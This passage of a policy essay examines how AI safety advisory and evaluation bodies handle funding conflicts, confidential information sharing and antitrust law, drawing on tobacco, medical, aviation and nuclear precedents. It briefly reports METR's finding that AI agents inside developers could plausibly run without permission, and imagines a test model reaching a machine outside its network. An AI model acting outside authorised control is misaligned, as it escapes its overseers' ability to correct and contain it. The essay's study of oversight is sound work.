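| Right to publish | HEI publishes welcome and unwelcome results | Bypassed: many grantees could publish freely, but some contracts restricted them |
| Restraint in public claims | No recommendations on policy | Missing: officials disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer |

The first row probably shows the most important difference. If HEI's board had tried to suppress a result that embarrassed vehicle makers, the EPA would have had strong reason to object. None of the tobacco council's funders had a similar reason to protect research that might hurt cigarette sales. The council's scientific advisers could reject a bad grant application, but they could not make the companies fund research on a better question or stop them from misusing the results.

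The comparison has a weakness. Vehicle makers could reduce emissions and go on selling cars, whereas cigarette makers had no safe version of their product to sell. Honest research threatened their whole business, so they might not have kept to HEI's rules.

Like the tobacco council, the Frontier Model Forum draws all its directors from the companies that pay for it. Nothing in its published record suggests a similar deception, and its members publicly acknowledge that their products could be dangerous. But if the members wanted to suppress an awkward finding, no director would have a professional duty to object on the public's behalf.

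### How much does sponsorship change the findings?

The tobacco council is an extreme case, and most company-funded research is not part of a fraud. The best evidence on more ordinary cases comes from medical research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funding source.

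| Outcome | Company-funded studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The product appears to work | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The last row suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their results.

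Company-funded studies did about as well as others on most of the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so poor laboratory or clinical methods do not seem to explain the gap. A company can run a careful trial and still get a favorable result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival or with too small a dose of a good one. It may also be slow to publish a disappointing trial. Reviewers who check only whether the researchers followed their method would miss both problems.

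Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. The evidence for a link is strong, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so some of the difference may have causes other than bias. For instance, companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

These figures also come from companies that were mostly funding studies of their own products. The funders of a shared body may disagree about a study that favors one of them. But they all have an interest in findings that make frontier models in general look safe, and adding more funders would not remove it. The body could reduce this bias by publishing a list of planned studies in advance, so that outsiders would notice if one never appeared.

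### The rules AI evaluators set themselves

Organisations that test frontier models disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR, the research non-profit that compares developers' safety policies, accepts none. It also turns down donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. But the companies give it free tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for), which it uses in large amounts. Its money comes from charitable donations, the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

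Apollo Research, another evaluator, charges for its work and says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should get a fair market price until the field develops something better. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it will not take other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. These rules prevent the crudest forms of influence, but a customer that dislikes the result can still hire a different evaluator next time.

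The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, is somewhere in between. It accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Miles Brundage. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that five companies had offered free use of their models by the time the institute launched, and that no donor supplies a majority of its funding.

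Unlike METR, AVERI takes donations from frontier companies' current and former employees, as long as they are not executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That may well be their motive, but they may also own shares that would fall in value if audits went badly. METR's rule avoids the need to guess at donors' motives.

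Another of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and writes standards for companies to meet. Kahn reports that, according to Brundage, the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. The insurer would therefore gain if AVERI persuaded more companies to buy audits, a conflict of interest that a rule about developers' money does not cover. AVERI does not plan to become a regular auditor, so any bias is more likely to affect its recommendations than its verdicts on particular models.

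The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, and some of AVERI's staff helped write it. Brundage calls it a great start but an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed one that specifies, for example, when a company should let auditors see how it trained a model and how to do this securely. Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, so it has the same weakness as the safety thresholds that developers choose for their own models.

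*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter plan. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models or might sell audits, so they would benefit if the plan succeeded, although several of the rules would also restrict them.

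These rules don't cover who should fund outside testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. This would stop a developer from withholding one evaluator's fee, but evaluators might then worry about pleasing the Forum.

### What independence costs

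Developers can reply that people with no ties to them know too little to give good advice. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can add independence and expertise, but treats their work as a supplement to the developers' own assessments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that an outside evaluator can refuse developers' money without losing access. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, yet Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR says it had more direct access to private information than earlier outside evaluations had. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale. The companies had no right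 to approve the public report.

The companies had other ways to influence the report. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

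METR deserves credit for saying so, and leaving out poorly supported claims is normally good practice. But readers cannot tell how many of the omitted claims METR would have kept if it had not needed the companies to cooperate again. Banning payments from developers does not stop an evaluator from depending on them for access.

A shared body could require its members to promise access for a fixed period, such as three years, and publish the name of any that withdrew. It could also report how many passages each company removed, without revealing their content. Some developers might refuse to join on these terms. METR may have had to let companies withdraw without being named to get four rivals to take part, and a first attempt with weak rules is probably more useful than a strict one that nobody joins. That reason will be less convincing if later rounds have the same rules.

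Expertise is harder to get without ties to the companies. Kahn reports that few people have the right mix of skills for auditing AI, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete directly with frontier companies for staff because the arguments it assesses increasingly depend on details of how those companies train their models. METR therefore needs donors willing to fund salaries close to the industry's. HEI could recruit more easily because many air pollution experts work at universities and do not want to work for carmakers.

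Long cooling-off periods would make the shortage worse. If an engineer leaves a developer and waits two years before advising anyone, much of what she knows will be about models no longer in use. The body could instead let her start work at once on how to run the break-in test, but keep her out of any judgement about her former employer until a year had passed and she had sold her shares. Similarly, it could ask engineers on loan from members to explain their methods and point out errors, but leave the conclusions to people with no stake in the answer.

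## Sharing confidential information without breaking competition law

An advisory body learns most from its members' failures, but these are what members least want rivals, regulators or journalists to hear about. Suppose one of the five developers runs the break-in test, decides its model is harmless, and discovers a month after release that the model can break into company networks. The testers had stopped each attempt after one hour, and the model needed three hours. The other four developers should know this before their next tests.

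A body can protect a developer that reports such a mistake in four ways:

- A trusted custodian receives the report. It neither competes with the members nor regulates them, and only a few of its staff see the original.
- The custodian removes identifying details, such as the developer's name, the model and the date.
- Members agree to limits on use. They may improve their own tests with the information but may not show it to their sales teams.
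- A law or contract keeps the report from the public, and sometimes from officials who could punish the developer.

Removing a developer's name may not conceal its identity when a body has only five members. If only two developers released a model that month, readers at the other three can narrow the source to those two. Totals can also reveal a member's results. If two developers report a total of seven failed tests, the one that had three can work out that the other had four. The custodian can refuse to publish totals from fewer than three contributors, wait a few months before sharing information, and pass on only what others need. In this case, they need to know only that a test with one-hour attempts can miss a model that succeeds in three hours.

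### The airlines' shared data

American airlines have a much larger arrangement of this kind. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, the non-profit that also runs the CVE catalogue, holds the data. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and voluntary reports in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes, and MITRE combines these with radar and weather records. More than 40 airlines take part, so an anonymous report is harder to trace than it would be among five developers.

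An airline can compare how often its planes approach a runway too fast with the average for other airlines, but it can't see a named competitor's figures. A board of government and industry representatives approves the studies. The FAA generally doesn't use the voluntary reports to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate violations. In 2012 Congress also exempted such data from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies.

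Pooling data can reveal a problem that no single airline could diagnose. An early ASIAS study found that planes from several airlines were getting terrain warnings in the same places near San Francisco Bay. This suggested the cause was how controllers routed traffic over the hills, rather than one airline's pilots. The FAA adjusted the altitudes.

But someone still has to act on the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years before the crash. The government and airlines had already been collecting this information.

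### Nuclear reports and the right to ask for them

INPO, the nuclear plant operators' institute, wrote candid reports on what had gone wrong at plants and circulated them among its members. It also gave copies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC didn't release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group in Ralph Nader's consumer movement, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, from which the nuclear industry had no special exemption. The NRC refused, and the lawsuit lasted eight years.

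INPO worried that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words might become public. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled seven to four that INPO's reports could stay secret. It held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. Companies that were required to hand over information still had to meet a harder test, for example by showing that disclosure would damage their competitive position. The dissenters, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to keep the harder test for everyone.

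The decision protected frank reporting but limited public access to the reports. The NRC could have ordered INPO to hand them over, but the court held that FOIA didn't oblige it to. A regulator and an industry can therefore keep information out of public view by keeping its submission voluntary. In 2019 the Supreme Court made secrecy easier still by dropping the requirement to show competitive harm, even for information that the government compels companies to submit.

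A developer that volunteers an account of its failed break-in test to CAISI could probably rely on these decisions. If it tells a private advisory body instead, FOIA doesn't apply, because the law covers only federal agencies. Neither route keeps the account from a court. Lawyers suing the developer can demand documents from the body, and the custodian can't start deleting originals once a lawsuit looks likely, so it should decide in advance how long it needs to keep them.

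### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or attack a network. Sharing is voluntary.

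The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, planning responses to incidents and designing safety tests. A developer that receives a report about a jailbreak of a rival's model may check whether its own model has the same weakness, but may not use the report to win the rival's customers.

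Members may use shared information to create training data that fixes a known safety gap. This is harder to police than other permitted uses because the engineers who do it may also build the company's products, and they can't forget what they have learned about a rival's model.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop advice and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

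The Forum says the exchange has improved members' safety and security, which is plausible but hard to check. Its progress update doesn't include the number of reports, how quickly members fixed the problems, or any example of an attack that sharing prevented. Publishing combined yearly totals for all six members would give outsiders some idea of how much they use the channel, without identifying anyone.

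The Forum also wants governments to keep this channel separate from mandatory incident reporting. It argues that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator. This makes sense for near misses. If the break-in model briefly reached a machine outside its practice network and did no damage, the other developers should hear about it even if no law requires a report. But a developer shouldn't be able to share a serious incident privately instead of reporting it to the regulator. A simple rule would be that sharing an incident doesn't change whether the developer has to report it.

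### When rivals may work together

Secrecy also makes outsiders suspicious, because competitors who regularly exchange confidential information could be running a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, describes two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

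Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or *per se*, and good intentions are no defence. They include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output solely to suppress competition. Courts judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the arrangement harms competition, and the companies can answer that it has benefits, such as a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that the companies could have got those benefits in a less restrictive way.

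If five developers jointly paid for the break-in study, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, because each developer would still decide what to build and when to release it, and customers would get safer models. If the five also promised that none would release a model before the others had finished testing, the court might treat that promise as an illegal limit on output.

Companies can't justify every restriction on competition by pointing to safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a group can't defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

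Joint safety work can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers over a joint pollution-control programme that dated from the 1950s. The companies had presented the programme as a way to get cleaner cars sooner. The government alleged that they had delayed pollution-control equipment by agreeing not to compete in developing or installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting this and accepted a ban on such agreements.

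Using a custodian doesn't solve the problem either. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had supplied current, private data on prices and occupancy to the same software provider, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The software recommended room rates. The arrangement resembles ASIAS in that competitors send private data to a third party and get something useful back, but knowing how often other airlines' planes approach too fast doesn't help an airline raise fares.

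In 2023, US antitrust agencies withdrew a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and costs, mainly in health care. Under that rule, a survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. A survey of the five developers would have failed this test for any figure weighted by revenue, because the largest earns 60% of their combined revenue.

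### How rivals misused two standards bodies

A body can break competition law even if its members never discuss prices. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers for a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. A vice-president of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the committee's chairman helped plan a letter to ASME asking, in effect, whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code.

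ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the reply without consulting the full committee. The reply, sent on ASME letterhead, suggested that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was liable for its volunteers' scheme. ASME hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it, but the volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers trusted them for that reason. The court thought making ASME pay would encourage it to supervise its volunteers.

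An AI advisory body could make the same mistake if it let a developer's employee rule, in the body's name, that a rival's break-in test was inadequate. The body should have people with no ties to either company write such rulings, and it should show a draft to the developer whose test is being judged.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote at the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law. The association was deciding whether to allow plastic conduit (the pipe that carries electrical wires) in more buildings. Allied Tube, which made steel conduit, and other steel companies spent more than $100,000 getting 230 recruits to join the association and attend the meeting. Their organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

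The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they said they were worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic. A jury still awarded a plastic manufacturer $3.8m, tripled by law. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which competitors may do together. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose voters had business interests in the result. Giving each member company one vote would prevent this kind of packing, but several companies could still combine against a smaller member.

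### Partial protection for research and standards

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. Someone who wins a private antitrust case normally collects triple damages, but if a venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of its written agreement, its members generally owe only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's aims.

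The protection covers research and testing, but not agreements to divide up markets or exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't require. The five developers could notify the government of their break-in study and share all its results, but the Act wouldn't protect a side agreement on release dates.

In 2004 Congress extended the same benefits to organisations that develop standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Congress deliberately excluded the companies that take part. Suppose a small developer proves that a biased standard cost it $20m. An organisation that had notified the government would owe $20m, but a large developer whose employee had helped bias the standard could owe $60m. This difference seems fair after *Hydrolevel*, although it may make careful companies nervous about lending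 their engineers.

The Frontier Model Forum would have difficulty qualifying as a standards organisation because only its six members sit on its board. It could more easily use the protection for joint research, at least for particular studies.

In a joint statement in 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. This information is usually technical, such as a malware signature, and reveals little about prices or business plans. The agencies cited a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department told EPRI, the electricity research institute, that it didn't intend to challenge EPRI's plan for sharing security information.

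Congress went further in 2015 and exempted exchanges of cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, under certain conditions. But the exemption had an expiry date, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. A body that relied on the exemption alone would have had to stop sharing during the lapse or accept more risk.

### The request for a waiver

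A developer that tells others about a jailbreak is doing much the same as a bank that shares a malware signature. Agreeing to build models more slowly, which developers began to discuss in 2026, is very different. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and suggested that the government mediate or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal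 agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work.

Safety standards and limits on progress raise different legal problems. Developers can probably discuss standards under existing law if they follow fair procedures and stay free to decide for themselves. But a limit on progress is close to a limit on output, and a waiver for conversations wouldn't obviously cover an agreement that resulted from them.

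Four current and former officials responded within a week. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, collected their remarks:

| Official | Position in September 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Stanley Woodward | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law leaves room for safety work, and any frontier developer that wants a meeting can have one |
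| Lina Khan | Former chair of the FTC | Existing laws already cover dangerous products, and AI has no exemption from them |
| Jonathan Kanter | Former head of the antitrust division | Genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it |

Ferguson used "moat-digging" to mean that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. They were asking both for new regulations, which might be expensive for small developers to follow, and for permission to coordinate with one another. An advisory body could strengthen this suspicion by keeping useful safety information from qualified outsiders. The Forum's plan to share information with non-members should help reduce it.

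Woodward was more encouraging. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber guidance to cover AI, and that no developer had asked his office for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Two days earlier, OpenAI's head of global policy had said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the companies evidently thought some cooperation was already lawful.

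The next day four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies' leaders had agreed, mainly through public statements supporting Amodei's essay, to slow development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

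Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the subscribers who are suing will also have to show what they lost. According to Legal 500, a judge in a separate 2026 case dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search engines, because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better ones. But the subscribers' lawsuit shows why friendly remarks from officials give companies only limited comfort, since official guidance can persuade a court but doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing.

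The request had apparently grown by 7 October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies were already free to do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggested.

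For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust specialists. Most of those who answered generally opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan, and one wanted the department to reply promptly.

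Another respondent raised the 1978 engineers' case and argued that officials shouldn't trade lost competition for safety at all. This is the hardest objection for Amodei, because his argument that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom is close to the engineers' claim that price competition made buildings dangerous. Kanter said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. But if Amodei is right about the pressure, a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't wait. The officials' answer works well for a body that gives advice, but it doesn't settle what to do if safety requires everyone to slow down.

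A law could limit the pace of AI development without an agreement between rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Companies can lawfully lobby Congress together for such limits, even if the limits would reduce competition.

### From a shared jailbreak to a shared release date

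An advisory body needs rules that its engineers can apply in a meeting without legal training. The categories below are rough because courts look at the facts of each arrangement, but they follow distinctions that lawyers and officials have drawn.

| Exchange between developers | Category | Reason | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Plainly lawful | Technical, and much like a cyber threat | Share only what others need to fix it |
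| Results of the joint break-in study | Plainly lawful | Each developer decides alone how to use them | Notify the government and publish the method |
| Combined figures on failed safety tests | Plainly lawful | They reveal little about any one company's plans | Require at least three contributors and delay publication |
| What an unreleased model can do | Doubtful | It may reveal a product and its timing | Tell the custodian, which warns others without naming the model |
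| A recommended threshold for adding safeguards | Doubtful | It could affect product design or exclude a small rival | Invite outside comments and let members decline |
| Refusing a competitor access to safety warnings | Doubtful | It could damage the competitor | Publish admission rules and allow appeals |
| A promise not to release until everyone passes a test | Dangerous | It limits what each company can sell | Publish the test and let each developer decide |
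| A common cap on computing power for training | Dangerous | It limits development directly | Ask legislators or a regulator to set it |
| An agreed release date or price | Dangerous | It replaces competition with a joint decision | None: keep it off the agenda |

Some information in the Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" is legally riskier to share than the rest. Mondaq lists discussions of model capabilities among those closer to the legal limit, yet developers can't prepare for a dangerous ability that nobody mentions. It would be fairly safe to warn that some frontier models can now get through a particular kind of network defence, but not to add that a member's next model will do so in March.

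OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a narrower exchange. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), each would let the other look for weaknesses in its commercially available models, and both would promise not to keep the other's data. Because customers can already use these models, the testers should learn less about future products than they would from unreleased ones.

Meetings also need routine precautions. The body should circulate an agenda, keep minutes, and have a competition lawyer present when a subject might raise competition concerns. If someone mentions a launch date, the lawyer should stop the discussion and record that it ended. Informal conversations after the meeting are harder to supervise.

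### The European position

European Union law also allows joint research and standards, but companies can break it without a formal agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices", which can include exchanging information that makes it easier to predict what a competitor will do. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official confirmed in March 2026 that this approach applies to pricing software. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice.

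Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, writing a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is open, nobody has to follow the result, and everyone can access it on fair terms. A restrictive agreement can also be legal if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, and defend that judgment later. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has promised to invite the main developers to discuss pacing AI, but these rules would still apply.

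In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint technical work, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

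## Authority without legal power at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators reveal far more to one another than AI developers do. About every two years, each plant admits a team from the operators' own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), including engineers from other power companies. The team watches the staff at work, lists the problems it finds and grades the plant. INPO can't fine anyone or close a reactor, but every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member since INPO opened.

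### A board of chief executives

The operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had already set up a group at EPRI to study the technical causes, but the accident also raised doubts about how companies chose and trained control-room staff. The presidential commission on the accident shared those doubts, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) acknowledges that the commission influenced the decision to create the institute.

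The members control INPO. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, elected every year by the members. A council made up mostly of outsiders had an advisory role. Formally, INPO is hardly more independent than the Frontier Model Forum, but its directors could order changes at their own plants, whereas most of the Forum's directors are policy or public-affairs staff. INPO also gave a separate, more independent board the power to decide whether a plant's training programmes keep their accreditation. No more than two of that board's five members can be utility representatives.

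INPO's budget for 2007 was $81.6m, nearly all of it from dues based on how many plant sites and reactors each member had. The budget averaged about $3m for each of the 27 members, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue in 2025. INPO's budget paid for about 300 permanent staff. Members also lent engineers to INPO for 18 to 24 months at a time, and these engineers made up about a third of its technical staff. In 2006, members supplied more than 600 other people for shorter visits.

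### Two weeks under inspection

Before a visit, the team studies the plant's operating data. It judges the plant against performance objectives, broad descriptions of excellent practice that INPO writes with the industry's help. These objectives often go beyond what the law requires. One that INPO used in 1985 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was that managers and supervisors should monitor and assess work at the station to improve it. That is too vague to be a standard, so INPO relies on experienced people to judge what they see.

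A team usually has 15 to 20 people. Some work for INPO, others are reactor operators and engineers from other companies, and an outside executive advises them. The team reviews operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and watches the control-room crew in a simulator. It also assesses the plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first.

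Much of an INPO evaluation consists of following people as they work. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, writes that 20 evaluators spent two weeks following jobs there in May 2021 and provisionally reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO has also tried other timetables. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial in which the team spent a week at the plant and a week in Atlanta reviewing its material, and a smaller group then returned to check the findings.

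Evaluators recommend a remedy for each area for improvement. At Peach Bottom in 1985, they found that supervisors did too little daily monitoring and coaching. They recommended that managers watch operations and maintenance more often, insist that staff follow the plant's own policies and make sure the problems they found were fixed.

At the end, the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive and often adds impressions it won't put in writing. The chief executive also gets a private grade for the plant. Grade 1 is excellent, and grade 5 means the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced. By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Bradshaw gives the scale as 1 to 4, so INPO may since have dropped the bottom grade.

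The grades began with INPO's 1983 workshop for chief executives. INPO gave the executives a set of indicators for every station, including an assessment of its overall performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees, who studies regulation, describes a more uncomfortable version in which INPO's president would show the latest grades, company by company, to a room full of chief executives.

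The plant then writes a response that commits it to specific changes, and INPO includes the response in the final report. The next team checks whether the changes worked. INPO visits weak plants sooner. If a company still does too little, INPO's president can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

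### Peers, directors, insurers and the regulator

Rees thinks this system works mainly because of peer pressure. He calls the system "communitarian regulation" because the operators came to see themselves as a community with common ideas about how to run a good plant, and could shame members who fell short. A chief executive whose plant got a bad grade sat among people whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

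Shame has less effect on an executive who thinks the grade is wrong. INPO can then take the matter to the company's directors, who hire and fire him. Once INPO has warned them in writing that a plant is dangerous, they can hardly claim after an accident that nobody told them.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) adds financial pressure. It is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, so an accident at one plant costs the others money. If 25 companies shared a $2bn loss equally, each would lose $80m, which gives them good reason to want careless members improved or expelled. Trout notes that a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect NEIL's premiums. Companies that need NEIL's insurance therefore have to join INPO, even though membership is formally voluntary.

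The operators of Three Mile Island already had liability cover from another insurer, the shareholder-owned American Nuclear Insurers, but it did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better. It could equally mean that insurance does little without inspectors and a tough regulator, both of which arrived or grew stronger at about the same time as NEIL.

The NRC, the federal regulator, stands behind this system and can order a plant to close. Trout cites Rees's later work with Neil Gunningham, in which they argue that the operators kept regulating themselves partly because they feared more government regulation if they stopped. INPO shares most of what it learns about a plant only with the owner, but it can't help conceal a violation. If it finds a defect that must be reported under federal rules, it tells the company and makes sure the NRC is informed.

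### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant was a test of all these pressures. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators told its owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was getting worse. The NRC had already fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately, and later in 1986 the NRC's chairman did the same. That November INPO raised the grade to 4.

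Witnesses later alleged that nearly every control-room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some time in the months before March 1987. INPO's evaluators had missed this. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the crews more professional, reported it to managers and, when that didn't work, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

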